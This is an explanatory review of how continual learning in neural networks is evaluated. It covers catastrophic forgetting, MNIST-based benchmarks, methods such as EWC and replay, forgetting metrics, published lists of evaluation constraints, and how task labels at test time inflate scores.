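# Constraints for realistic evaluation of continual learning

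## What continual learning is and how it is usually tested

Continual learning means training one machine learning model on data that arrive in sequence, from sources that change over time, while keeping what the model learned earlier. Ordinary training avoids the problem of forgetting because the developer collects all the data, shuffles them and feeds the model small random batches, so every kind of example keeps appearing until training stops. In continual learning, the data come in blocks, and an old block is mostly unavailable by the time a new one arrives.

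Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, give a definition that fits most of the literature. The training data are split into sets D_1, D_2, …, D_T. Each set D_t contains inputs paired with their correct labels, all drawn from one fixed distribution, called a task. A single model trains on the sets in order, without deliberately revisiting earlier ones, and should end up predicting well on data from any of the T tasks. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, state the same goal as an optimisation problem. If L_t is the loss on task t, which grows with the model's errors on that task, the goal is to minimise L_1 + L_2 + … + L_T with access only to the loss of the current task.

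Researchers don't always apply the condition about old data strictly. Farquhar and Gal point out that some keep a small sample from each old task, and others let the model return to every task several times.

The reasons for wanting such a model vary. In one of Farquhar and Gal's cases, a hospital develops a diagnostic system on its own patients and a second hospital refines it on a different population, but the first hospital's data may not leave the building. In another, a system that serves advertisements takes in too much data to store. A Mars rover meets soil looser or coarser than any it has driven on, and has to adapt without losing its ability to manoeuvre on the old ground. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, add expense, since companies tend to retrain their networks from scratch on all their data at regular intervals because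 updating on the new data alone does not work. These motives imply different restrictions. Privacy law may rule out keeping even one old record, whereas a company worried about its computing bill can store as much as it likes but has to economise on training.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Updating on new data alone fails because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on something new abruptly, and sometimes completely, loses its earlier abilities. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums that involve adding one, then on sums that involve adding two. After a single round of the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones. This result contradicted a 1986 speculation by Hinton and others that the many small adjustments a new task requires would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks.

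Training changes a network's parameters (the numerical weights on its connections) in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the current loss. The loss on task 2 doesn't include task 1, so the parameters move away from the values that worked for task 1. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so the problem is not a lack of capacity. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue that many parameter settings of a large network perform equally well, so there is probably a good setting for task 2 close to the one already found for task 1. Plain training does not steer the parameters towards that nearby setting.

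### Two test beds made from handwritten digits

Most experiments turn an ordinary dataset into a sequence of tasks. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and Kira, 2018) names splitting and permutation as the two usual ways to do this. The dataset is usually MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

Split MNIST divides the digits into five tasks of two. The network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Zenke and colleagues introduced it in this form, using a small network that made ten passes over each task's data. When they trained it with no protection against forgetting, its accuracy on the first two tasks fell to about 50%, or chance, after all five tasks.

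Permuted MNIST uses all ten digits in every task but scrambles the images. For each task, the experimenter draws one random rearrangement of the pixel positions and applies it to every image, so the digits are unrecognisable to a person but consistent within the task. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) devised the test in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, with only one old task and one new one. They wanted to know whether a network could keep its general representation of a pen stroke and relearn only which pixels make one up, much as a Spanish speaker learning Italian keeps the grammar and changes the words. Their networks seemed not to do this. Others then lengthened the sequence. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) uses ten scramblings, and *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*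 (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses twenty, with only 1,000 training images for each. According to *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), the test had largely gone out of use by 2022 because it was too artificial. Many of the field's best-known methods, however, first became known for their results on it.

The classifier's output layer matters as much as the choice of images. It has one unit for each possible answer, and the unit with the highest value gives the prediction. In a multi-head network, each task has its own output units, which for Split MNIST means five pairs. For a test image of a 1, the experimenter also tells the network which task the image belongs to, so it chooses only between 0 and 1. A single-head network has one set of units for all tasks and must choose among all ten digits without being told the task. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental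 Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) describes the difference using label sets, where Y_k is the set of labels in task k. After k tasks, the multi-head test on task k allows only labels from Y_k, while the single-head test allows any label from Y_1 through Y_k.

Zenke and colleagues used multiple heads to avoid interference between digits in the output layer as the mix of labels changed during training. Most later papers on Split MNIST did the same, although the same method can perform very well with several heads and very poorly with one. Networks trained on Permuted MNIST usually have a single set of ten outputs, because the answer is always a digit and the network doesn't need to identify which permutation was applied.

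### How methods protect old tasks

Regularisation-based methods add a penalty to the loss for moving weights that mattered before. The best-known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick and colleagues. After task A has left the weights at the values θ_A, training on task B minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

The sum runs over all the weights. Each term acts like a spring that pulls weight i back towards its old value, with a stiffness set by F_i. λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which is the squared gradient of the network's log-probability for a label with respect to weight i, averaged over the data of task A. If F_i is large, a small change in the weight would considerably alter the network's predictions on task A.

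The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a set of weights given both datasets equals the log-probability of B's data under those weights plus the log-probability of the weights given A's data. The last term contains all the information about task A. It is too complicated to compute exactly, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on θ_A, using F to set the curve's sharpness. Farquhar and Gal call this family of methods prior-focused because what the model learned before serves as the prior for what it learns next.

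Kirkpatrick and colleagues found on Permuted MNIST that it matters to give each weight its own stiffness. With equally stiff springs on all weights, the network remembered task A fairly well but could not learn task B properly, whereas with EWC it managed both. A 2025 replication with the same title, by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also found much less forgetting with EWC than with unprotected training, on both permuted and rotated digits, though the network learned the new tasks slightly less well.

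Replay takes a more direct route and trains on old data, or substitutes for them, alongside the new. Van de Ven and Tolias weight the two parts by the number of tasks so far, N:

L = (1/N) · L_new + (1 − 1/N) · L_replay

During the fifth task, the new data thus carry one fifth of the weight and the old material four fifths. L_replay is the loss on a buffer of examples kept from earlier tasks, or on artificial examples from a second model that has learned to imitate the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the buffer would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato instead fix the buffer at M examples and divide them among the tasks. Their method also uses the buffer differently. It lowers the loss on the new data while requiring that the loss on each old task's stored examples does not rise, so performance on old tasks may improve but should not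 get worse.

A third family gives each task some parts of its own. In the simplest version the model computes

f(x, t) = h_t(g(x))

where g is the portion of the network that all tasks share and h_t belongs to task t alone. A multi-head network is a mild case, with only the last layer separate. At the other extreme nothing is shared and every task has a complete network to itself. Zenke and colleagues describe an intermediate design, due to Rusu and others, that copies the existing network and adds new features for each new task. It prevents forgetting entirely, and the network gets bigger with every task. The formula also shows a less visible cost, which is that t appears among the inputs. Someone has to say which task a test item comes from, or the system has to work it out, and van de Ven and colleagues (2024) note that working it out is itself a hard continual learning problem, because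 the network never sees the tasks side by side.

### Measuring what survives

After each task the experimenter tests the model on every task so far and records a(t, j), the accuracy on task j after training on task t. A made-up run with three tasks might look like this:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.90 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | – |
| After task 3 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

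Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, A_T = (1/T) · Σ_j a(T, j), which here gives 0.82. For forgetting, Chaudhry and colleagues compare each old task's final accuracy with the best it ever reached:

f_j = max over t < T of a(t, j), minus a(T, j)

Task 1 peaked at 0.94 and finished at 0.70, a loss of 0.24, and task 2 lost 0.16, so the average forgetting over the two old tasks is 0.20. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato instead use backward transfer, the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy measured immediately after training on it, which averages −0.18 on the same table. The two differ in size because task 1 improved while the network was learning task 2 and then lost that gain. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer to measure from the maximum because that counts the lost gain as forgetting.

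Average accuracy alone can mislead. In an example from van de Ven and colleagues (2024), a model that has forgotten its first task (0%) but learned its second (100%) has the same average as one that remembers the first (100%) but has not learned the second (0%). To measure failure to learn new tasks, Chaudhry and colleagues define intransigence as a reference model's accuracy on the newest task minus the continual learner's, where the reference model is trained on all the data so far. If the reference model scored 0.97 on task 3 in the table, intransigence would be 0.03.

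Scores also need baselines for comparison. The usual lower bound is naive fine-tuning, which trains on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting, and the upper bound is joint training on the data of all tasks together. On single-head Split MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias measured an average accuracy of 19.9% for naive fine-tuning and 97.9% for joint training. A network that classified only the latest pair of digits correctly would score about 20%, because that pair is one of five tasks. On Permuted MNIST with ten shared outputs, the figures were 78.5% and 97.6%, so there is much less forgetting for a method to prevent.

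Methods can score outside these "bounds". In the same Permuted MNIST experiment, Learning without Forgetting, which replays the current task's images with labels from the old network, scored 72.6%, well below training with no protection against forgetting. On rotated digits, the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato reached 86% after one pass through the data, against 83% for a network trained on the same data shuffled together. Both bounds are still useful as reference points.

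### A test that fits the definition

EWC scored 94.3% on ten-task Permuted MNIST, close to joint training, but 20.0% on single-head Split MNIST in the same study, no better than naive fine-tuning. Both tests fit the definition of continual learning, in which one model learns from a sequence of datasets without returning to old data. Farquhar and Gal accept that Permuted MNIST fits but call it an unrealistic best case, because a change of terrain would not randomly rewire a rover's sensors. Multi-head Split MNIST also fits, but it assumes a reliable label for the task each image belongs to, and anyone with that label could usually do better by training a separate classifier for each task. Farquhar and Gal proposed five conditions for a sounder test because a method can do well on a benchmark that fits the definition and still fail in the applications it was meant for, such as in a hospital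 or on a rover.

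## The published lists of constraints

Farquhar and Gal did not propose one benchmark for everybody, because a specialised dataset would serve only its own subfield. They wrote five conditions that an experimenter can apply to any dataset:

1. Tasks resemble one another. Early in training on a new task, its inputs should at least sometimes lead the model to predict an old class with confidence.
2. All tasks share one output head. An experimenter who gives each task its own head must say so prominently.
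3. The model gets no task label at test time.
4. The model does not retrain on old tasks.
5. There are more than two tasks.

The first condition comes from a weakness of Permuted MNIST. Scrambled digits look unlike anything the network was trained on, so it spreads its predictions over all ten classes, which causes smaller weight changes than confident mistakes would. Real tasks are rarely this different from each other. For example, a hospital's new patients resemble its earlier ones but may still differ enough to cause forgetting.

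The second and third conditions usually go together, because a network with several heads needs a task label to pick one, but an experimenter can meet either without the other. The doctoral thesis *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (Aljundi, 2019) describes Expert Gate, which keeps a specialist network for each task and trains a gate to send every input to the right one. The specialists share no head, and the system needs no task label. Conversely, a network with ten shared outputs still benefits from the task label if the tester considers only the two outputs that belong to the image's task.

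Farquhar and Gal intend the fourth condition to be strict, ruling out the storage of even small samples in order to protect privacy. One method in their experiments stores 40 examples from each task, so they distinguish a strict version of their test, in which the learner stores no examples.

### Respecting a condition or declaring its absence

Farquhar and Gal ask authors to meet each condition or state that they have not. A reader cannot interpret a score of 98% on Split MNIST without knowing how many heads the network had. Farquhar and Gal offer single-head Split MNIST as an example that meets all five conditions. A 7 can look much like a 1, one set of outputs serves all five tasks, the network gets no task label at test time, and it trains on each task once. In 2018 they knew of no regularisation-based method that had performed well in any test of this kind.

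The rule doesn't ban any experiment. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, compared eleven methods using separate heads and known task labels. They agreed with Farquhar and Gal that this setup hides the true difficulty of the problem, but explained that most existing methods would need major changes to be compared without it. This properly declares the restriction, but it doesn't make the scores more general. PackNet, the clear winner, reserves part of the network for each task and cannot run without the task label, so its lead doesn't carry over to settings without labels.

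### Harder conditions and harder datasets

After the five conditions, Farquhar and Gal list six harder challenges. The learner may not know when a new task begins, the data may change gradually, tasks may share classes, and sequences may be extremely long. Methods should also update quickly and work within a small, fixed memory.

The five constraints therefore don't include fixed memory, and a method can meet all of them while its storage keeps growing. Encoder-based lifelong learning, one of the methods in the survey by De Lange and colleagues, stores no old images but adds a small network for every task it learns.

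An experimenter could build all six challenges into Split MNIST. They could stop telling the model when a new task begins, or change the mix of digits gradually by varying the probability of drawing each class. They could repeat the same digit in several tasks in different colours, and lengthen the sequence with characters from another source. To cover the last two challenges, they could time the training on each task and record its memory use.

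Farquhar and Gal preferred such extensions because they saw a risk that researchers would move to more complex datasets before they had a sound experimental design. If a method fails on handwritten digits under the five conditions, switching to photographs and relaxing the conditions would hide the problem. De Lange and colleagues, by contrast, objected that the evidence came only from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, an equally small set of clothing images, and that both are far from the data a deployed system would encounter.

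Their own results partly support them. Learning without Forgetting nearly matched the best regularisation-based method on Tiny ImageNet, a balanced set of small photographs, scoring 48% against 49%. On a sequence of very different recognition tasks, it scored 31% against 46%. Harder data can thus reveal a weakness that doesn't show on easy data. But all these scores relied on task labels, so they don't address Farquhar and Gal's point about design.

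### Later lists

Aljundi, who is also the second author of the survey, and De Lange and colleagues give the same ten desiderata in the same order:

- constant memory
- no task boundaries
- online learning, without long offline training on large batches
- forward transfer, where old knowledge helps with new tasks
- backward transfer, where new tasks preferably improve old ones
- no restriction to one type of problem, such as classification
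- the ability to learn from unlabelled data
- no task label at test time
- the ability to benefit when an old task returns
- graceful forgetting of unimportant information

Aljundi's ten items are mostly properties of an ideal system, whereas Farquhar and Gal wrote rules for experiments. An experimenter can withhold a label but can only measure backward transfer, not impose it. Aljundi asks researchers to aim for "some if not all" of the ten, and notes that online learning is the one they violate most often, because learning strictly one example at a time is so difficult.

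This list and Farquhar and Gal's five share only one item, the absence of task labels at test time. Their requirements about old tasks address different situations. Farquhar and Gal forbid the learner to go back to data it was supposed to have given up, while Aljundi wants the system to benefit when the stream happens to return to an old task, as when a rover returns to sandy ground.

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduces MNIST-360, a test stream that presents two neighbouring digits at a time, slowly rotates them, and after a fixed number of steps replaces the lower digit with the next one up. The stream leaves out 9 because a rotated 6 would look like one. It goes through all nine pairs three times, but the network sees each image only once.

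Buzzega and colleagues took three conditions from the survey and called the result general continual learning: no reliance on task boundaries during training, no task labels at test time, and a bounded memory. Only three of the earlier methods they reviewed met all the conditions, and all three were forms of replay. The conditions don't limit training time, so meta-experience replay qualified even though it needed about 300 hours on a sequence of small photographs that Buzzega and colleagues' own method finished in 2.5.

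Memory limits also vary in what they cover. Aljundi and De Lange and colleagues require that memory stay constant as the number of tasks or the length of the stream grows. Buzzega and colleagues count gradient episodic memory, the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, as meeting their memory condition. De Lange and colleagues put its extra storage at T·M + R, where T is the number of tasks so far, M the size of the model and R the size of the buffer. The buffer is fixed, but the method also keeps gradients for each old task, so its storage grows with the number of tasks.

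In *Continual Learning for Robotics*, Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues (2019) require a bound on both memory and computation at every step, because the number of training sets may be unlimited. They call any approach without the memory bound a relaxation of the problem. They consider it desirable, but not required, to store no raw data, learn from one example at a time and work without a task signal.

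Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, adopted Farquhar and Gal's five conditions. They sorted Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014 by date and divided them into periods. Ten of the periods serve as tasks, each with 3,300 labelled images of the same eleven classes, such as cameras, computers and cosplay. Because the classes stay the same, the model needs only one output head. It is not told which period a test photograph comes from. Lin and colleagues word the fourth condition more loosely, as a ban on "unconstrained" retraining, and let each method store one period's worth of images. They add a sixth condition, that the test data come from a later period than the training data, because a deployed model always faces data newer than its training data.

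CLEAR also meets the first condition without the difficulty that motivated it. When a 7 looks like a 1, the resemblance misleads the network, but when a camera from 2013 looks like one from 2008, the resemblance helps because the old answer is still correct. EWC was about as accurate on photographs from past periods (76.5%) as on those from the period it had just learned (76.6%), so there was hardly any forgetting to prevent. Lin and colleagues wanted smooth change and regard the abrupt shifts of older benchmarks as artificially hard, whereas Farquhar and Gal were looking for the cases in which methods break.

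In *LibContinual*, a software library with nineteen methods, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) challenge three evaluation habits. Researchers let a model pass over each task's data many times, compare methods without a common measure of memory, and build each task from related classes. Li and colleagues instead allow a single pass over each task's data. They also convert everything a method stores, whether images, features or copies of the model, into megabytes and give every method the same total memory.

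Their remedy for the third is to pool the classes of several datasets, shuffle them and divide them among tasks, so that one task may include a handwritten digit, an animal and a garment. Usually the classes of a task come from a single dataset, and the model can exploit that shared context. Shuffling should also help meet Farquhar and Gal's first condition, since a digit in one task may look like a different digit in another.

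Liu, Zhang and colleagues base their constraints on human learning in *Benchmarking Continual Learning from Cognitive Perspectives* (2023). A method should adapt to sequences of different lengths, be sensitive to changes between tasks, and use little memory and training time. No method they tested satisfied all three constraints.

The table shows which lists include each of the main constraints. "Further" marks an item from Farquhar and Gal's second list. A dash means only that a paper does not list the constraint, though its tests may still meet it. Li and colleagues, for instance, run most of their tests without task labels.

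| Constraint | Farquhar and Gal | Aljundi; De Lange and colleagues | Lesort and colleagues | Buzzega and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resemble one another | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Shared output head | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |
| No task labels at test time | yes | yes | desirable | yes | yes | – |
| No retraining on old data | yes | – | desirable (no stored raw data) | – | limited storage allowed | – |
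| More than two tasks | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |
| No task boundaries in training | further | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Fixed memory | further | yes | required | yes | – | yes, in megabytes |
| Limited time or computation | further | – | required | – | – | – |
| Online learning | – | yes | desirable | – | – | yes |
| Test data from a later period | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Unrelated classes within a task | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

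### Three reasons for a constraint

Some constraints reflect the conditions of a particular application. This is almost the only reason for the ban on retraining, since a hospital, for example, may have to delete its records. Online learning suits a robot whose sensor readings are available only as they arrive, and testing on later data reflects the months a company may spend on labelling, training and deployment. Removing task boundaries is also realistic, since changes in a real data stream are seldom marked. Any of these constraints may be unnecessary in a different application.

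Other constraints matter because methods score alike without them. When Farquhar and Gal gave each task its own head, pure regularisation and stored examples scored about the same on Split MNIST, and they differed only when the tasks shared a head. The constraints on resemblance between tasks and on mixing unrelated classes exist for the same reason. So a researcher who wants to claim that one method forgets less than another needs these constraints whatever the application. A company that always has task labels might not mind that the methods tie, and could pick the cheapest.

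Both reasons support two of the five conditions. Most applications involve more than two tasks, and a method that protects one old task may fail to protect several. Many applications also provide no task labels, and a test that provides them can hide forgetting.

Limits on memory and computation make resource use comparable. *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (2022), a review, points out that without constraints, any scenario can be solved simply by storing every example and retraining whenever the system has to make a decision. The resources this takes grow at least in proportion to the amount of data. A limit rules out this solution, but a fair comparison also needs the same limit for every method. In experiments by Buzzega and colleagues, plain replay without task labels scored 45% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, when its buffer was limited to 200 images,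 and 82% when the limit was 5,120. Giving all methods the same limit matters more than its exact size, unless the limit represents real hardware, such as the computer on a rover.

### The objection that no list fits every application

In *CLEVA-Compass*, Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2021) argue that searching for a precise list is a mistake. Continual learning borrows from several neighbouring fields, each with its own assumptions. Online learning assumes that the model sees every example once, while open-world learning assumes that unknown kinds of input will appear during testing. An experimenter can combine these assumptions in many legitimate ways, and a strict list would favour a few of those combinations.

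The CLEVA-Compass is a chart for reporting how a continual learning study was evaluated. A star-shaped plot in the middle shows which assumptions the study makes, for example whether it specifies task boundaries or keeps a memory of old examples. An outer ring shows which measurements the study reports. Two studies whose plots have different shapes are probably not comparable, even if both used the same images.

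Farquhar and Gal accept part of this. They say that authors may deliberately set the conditions aside, and give the example of Nguyen and colleagues, whose variational continual learning aims mainly at fast adaptation to new tasks. For that purpose, it is reasonable to assume known task labels and store a little old data. Simulators are another plausible exception. Farquhar and Gal call it unrepresentative to revisit each dataset several times, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did, because old data are normally no longer available. That objection is much weaker for a video game that an agent can restart at any time.

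The chart by Mundt and colleagues in effect asks researchers to declare more about their tests but drops the minimum requirements. This works well for constraints that copy an application, but less well when leaving out a constraint hides differences between methods. For example, readers can learn from the chart that a test used separate heads, but not how the methods would have differed with a shared head.

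Farquhar and Gal's five conditions suit a hospital better than a company worried about its computing bill, because they forbid storing data that the company is allowed to keep, and they don't limit computation.

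## No task labels at test time

Farquhar and Gal's third condition bars the experimenter from giving the model a test item's task label. On Split MNIST, the label doesn't identify the digit, but it rules out eight of the ten possible answers. For items from earlier tasks, those eight include the recently learned digits that a forgetful network tends to predict.

### How a label corrects a wrong answer

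Suppose a network with ten shared outputs has trained on all five tasks of Split MNIST and now receives an image of a 1. The scores in the table are invented, but they follow an example from Farquhar and Gal, in which a network that has finished the first four tasks mistakes a 1 for a 7 because it trained on 7s more recently.

| Task | Output scores | Probability of each digit | Total for the task |
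|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0: 1.0, 1: 4.0 | 0.4%, 8.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 2: 0.0, 3: 0.5 | 0.2%, 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 4: 1.5, 5: 0.5 | 0.7%, 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 6: 0.0, 7: 6.0 | 0.2%, 63.1% | 63.3% |
| 5 | 8: 3.0, 9: 5.0 | 3.1%, 23.2% | 26.4% |

The network computes the probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum over all ten digits. The 7 has the highest probability, 63%, and the 1 comes third, behind the 9. Now the experimenter reveals that the image belongs to task 1 and compares only the outputs for 0 and 1. The 1 has the higher score, 4.0 against 1.0, and rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 100% gives it about 95%. The test records a correct answer, although no weight has changed and the network still scores 7 and 9 above 1.

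The low score for 1 comes from the later training. For each training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to output k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of digit k, and y_k is 1 for the correct digit and 0 otherwise. During task 4 every image is a 6 or a 7, so y is always 0 for the digit 1, and each step pushes the score for 1 down a little. There are no images of a 1 to push it back up. If each task has its own head, only the current task's outputs are trained, so task 4 doesn't directly lower the scores for 0 and 1, though the shared layers below them still change.

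A network can also use the task label in its hidden layers. Context-dependent gating, for example, switches off a different random subset of hidden units for each task, so it needs the label at test time to restore the right subset. Van de Ven and Tolias therefore classify tests by the information available at test time rather than by the number of heads. Counting heads can also mislead because a method tested with a single head may effectively learn a different head for each task, as Farquhar and Gal note of a method by Hu and colleagues.

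### Picking the task and picking the class

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, write the probability of a class as a product:

P(class) = P(task) × P(class, given the task)

For the image in the table, the probability of a 1 is 0.090 × 0.95 = 0.085. A task label sets the first factor, the probability of the task, to 1, leaving 0.95. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, so the losses from the two factors add. Here the total of 2.46 consists of 2.41 for the task and 0.05 for the digit within the task, and a test with task labels would measure only the 0.05.

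Kim and colleagues prove that classifying well without task labels requires predicting both the task and the class within it well. If the losses for these two predictions are at most δ and ε, the overall loss is at most δ + ε. Conversely, any classifier with an overall loss of at most η can be used to make both predictions, each with a loss of at most η. This holds even for a network that never computes the task as a separate step, as long as no input belongs to two tasks.

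Picking the task is hard because the network has to draw boundaries between classes that it never sees together. Kim and colleagues show that the problem is closely tied to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising that an input is unlike the training data. If every task has a model that can reliably reject images from other tasks, the system can find the right task by elimination. They therefore combined such detectors with methods designed for known task labels, which had almost no forgetting.

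Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that an ordinary out-of-distribution detector ignores useful information, since a continual learner can also compare against stored examples and the other tasks' models. *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) adds an "unknown" output to each task's head and trains it on stored images from the other tasks. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) looks for detectors that work without stored images. Like Expert Gate, these systems meet Farquhar and Gal's third condition by working out the task from the image.

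A model can do without task labels at test time only if the image reveals the task. According to *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026), the lowest average loss that any single model can reach without the label equals the conditional mutual information I(T; Y | X). This is how much information the task T adds about the answer Y once the input X is known. On Split MNIST it is zero, because an image of a 1 can only come from task 1.

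A model needs the task label when two tasks require different answers for the same image. Suppose one task is to decide whether a digit is odd, another is to decide whether it is greater than four, and both use the same yes and no outputs. For an image of a 3, the answer is yes in the first task and no in the second. Without the label, no model can do better than chance on this image, even if it remembers both tasks perfectly, so its errors would not measure forgetting.

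### Three versions of the same experiment

Farquhar and Gal tested the effect of labels by running the same methods on Split MNIST in three ways. They repeated the tests on FashionMNIST with a larger network.

Most of their methods were versions of variational continual learning (VCL), which keeps a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. The distribution after one task becomes the prior for the next. They ran VCL alone and with a coreset, a small sample of 40 stored images per task that the network trains on again before each test. A third version used the coreset but reset the prior for every task. They compared these with EWC and a form of generative replay, which trains image generators on each task's classes and mixes 6,000 artificial images of each old class into later training.

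In the single-head version, the network had ten shared outputs and received no task label. VCL without a coreset and EWC both got only the most recent task right. When VCL had a coreset, all of its success came from the coreset. Generative replay averaged 96% accuracy on the digits. The ranking was the same on FashionMNIST, though VCL fell further behind.

In the multi-head version, every method succeeded on the digits. On FashionMNIST they all scored about the same, though VCL did slightly worse without a coreset.

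The experimenters trained the masked version exactly like the single-head version, but at test time they set the outputs of all other tasks to zero before picking the most probable class. Every method again succeeded on the digits, and the FashionMNIST results still did not separate the methods that store or generate old data from those that don't.

Only the single-head version separated the methods, and the masked version shows why. A multi-head network differs from a single-head one in both training and testing, so either could explain its better score. Masking changes only the test. VCL must therefore have still been able to tell a 0 from a 1 after all five tasks, and lost only the ability to rank a 1 above the digits of later tasks.

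A user who needs a digit reader still gets a wrong digit from VCL, even though the method arguably protected what the network had learned. The network never saw a 1 and a 7 in the same task, so it never learned to compare them.

The experiment gives limited evidence about particular methods. Farquhar and Gal ran VCL and EWC on different kinds of network, so they advise caution in comparing the scores. They also used a modest penalty strength for EWC and said the value made little difference, but it remains unclear whether a much stronger penalty would have prevented EWC's failure.

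### Three scenarios and their scores

Van de Ven and Tolias answer that question. They searched a much wider range of penalty strengths and chose values several orders of magnitude larger than usual. They also turned the distinction between labelled and unlabelled tests into three scenarios, each of which they applied to the same sequence of digits:

- In task-incremental learning the model receives the task label. On Split MNIST it has to say whether an image shows the first or the second digit of a known pair.
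- In domain-incremental learning it receives no label and doesn't need to find the task. It still says "first" or "second", which on these pairs amounts to saying whether the digit is even or odd.
- In class-incremental learning it receives no label and has to name the digit, so it must in effect work out the task.

The table shows the average accuracy (%) over all five tasks after training, as a mean over 20 runs with different random seeds. For comparison, the last row gives the calculated accuracy of a network that gets the last task entirely right and has forgotten the other four.

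| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 87.19 | 59.21 | 19.90 |
| EWC | 98.64 | 63.95 | 20.01 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.57 | 71.50 | 23.85 |
| Generative replay with distillation | 99.61 | 96.83 | 91.79 |
| Joint training | 99.66 | 98.42 | 97.94 |
| Only the last task survives | 60 | 60 | 20 |

In the class-incremental column, a score of about 20% indicates a network that recognizes only the last pair of digits, rather than one that recognizes all ten digits poorly. EWC scored 20.01%, so even at the best penalty strength van de Ven and Tolias found, it left the network unable to identify the first eight digits.

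Complete forgetting gives a higher score in the other two columns because a network that has forgotten a pair still has an even chance of guessing right. A network that scores 100% on the last task and 50% on the other four averages 60%. EWC's 63.95% in the domain-incremental test is therefore only about four points above complete forgetting, and comparing it with zero would wrongly suggest that EWC kept most of its knowledge.

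Generative replay with distillation loses less than eight points between the first column and the last. It labels each artificial image with the full set of probabilities from a copy of the old network instead of a single digit. Joint training loses less than two points, so the images contain enough information to identify the task. The methods that fail therefore fail because the tasks arrive in sequence.

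On Permuted MNIST, the task label seems to matter much less. When the network only had to identify the digit, EWC scored 94.74% with the label and 94.31% without it. Van de Ven and Tolias suspected that this was because the label was used to choose a set of outputs, whereas information about scrambled pixels would be more useful in the lower layers. When they added context-dependent gating, which uses the label in the hidden layers, every method's task-incremental score rose. In the class-incremental version, the network has to identify both the digit and the permutation, which makes 100 classes, and EWC's score fell to 25.04%.

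### Simple baselines with and without labels

Task labels also make it hard to tell whether a protective method helps. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* used the same three scenarios on Split MNIST, with ten runs and four passes over each task's data. With labels, naive fine-tuning reached 93.46% accuracy using Adam, the most common optimiser (the rule that sets the size of each training step). It reached 97.98% with plain stochastic gradient descent and 98.06% with Adagrad, which shrinks the steps for weights that have already received large updates. EWC trained with Adam reached 97.70%, so changing the optimiser improved accuracy as much as adding EWC did.

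A penalty on weight changes that treats all weights as equally important scored 98.18%, also slightly more than EWC. The same kind of penalty kept Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network from learning new permuted tasks properly, but the Split MNIST tasks are so easy with task labels that EWC's advantage does not show.

When the model had no task labels and had to choose among ten answers, the three optimisers, EWC and synaptic intelligence (the method of Zenke and colleagues) all scored between 19% and 20%. The uniform penalty scored 22.52%. Replay of 1,100 randomly chosen images, which used as much memory as the extra values in a common variant of EWC, scored 90.78%, within two points of gradient episodic memory and generative replay. The large gap in this test is between methods with old data and methods without it. In the labelled test, all of these methods scored between 93% and 100%.

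### How the task label returns through test batches

Test batches can reveal the task even when the experimenter withholds the label. Models usually process test images in batches, and many experimenters evaluate one task after another, so every image in a batch comes from the same task. If a model's prediction for one image depends on the others in its batch, the batch gives it information about the task, as a label would.

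iTAML, a class-incremental method by Rajasegaran, Khan and colleagues (2020), relies on this openly. At test time the model receives a group of images that all belong to one unknown task. For each image it records the highest score among each task's outputs, adds these up over the group and picks the task with the largest total. It then takes a training step on stored examples from that task and classifies the images within it.

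Picking the task is much easier with a group of images because errors on single images average out. Suppose there are ten tasks of ten classes, and the model names the right class for only 20% of images. If its mistakes spread evenly over the other classes, it picks the right task from a single image 27% of the time. For a group of 20, the formula of Rajasegaran and colleagues gives 94%. The formula is optimistic because it treats three images assigned to the right task as enough, even though another task could get more. In their experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the model still found the right task more than 95% of the time with groups of 20.

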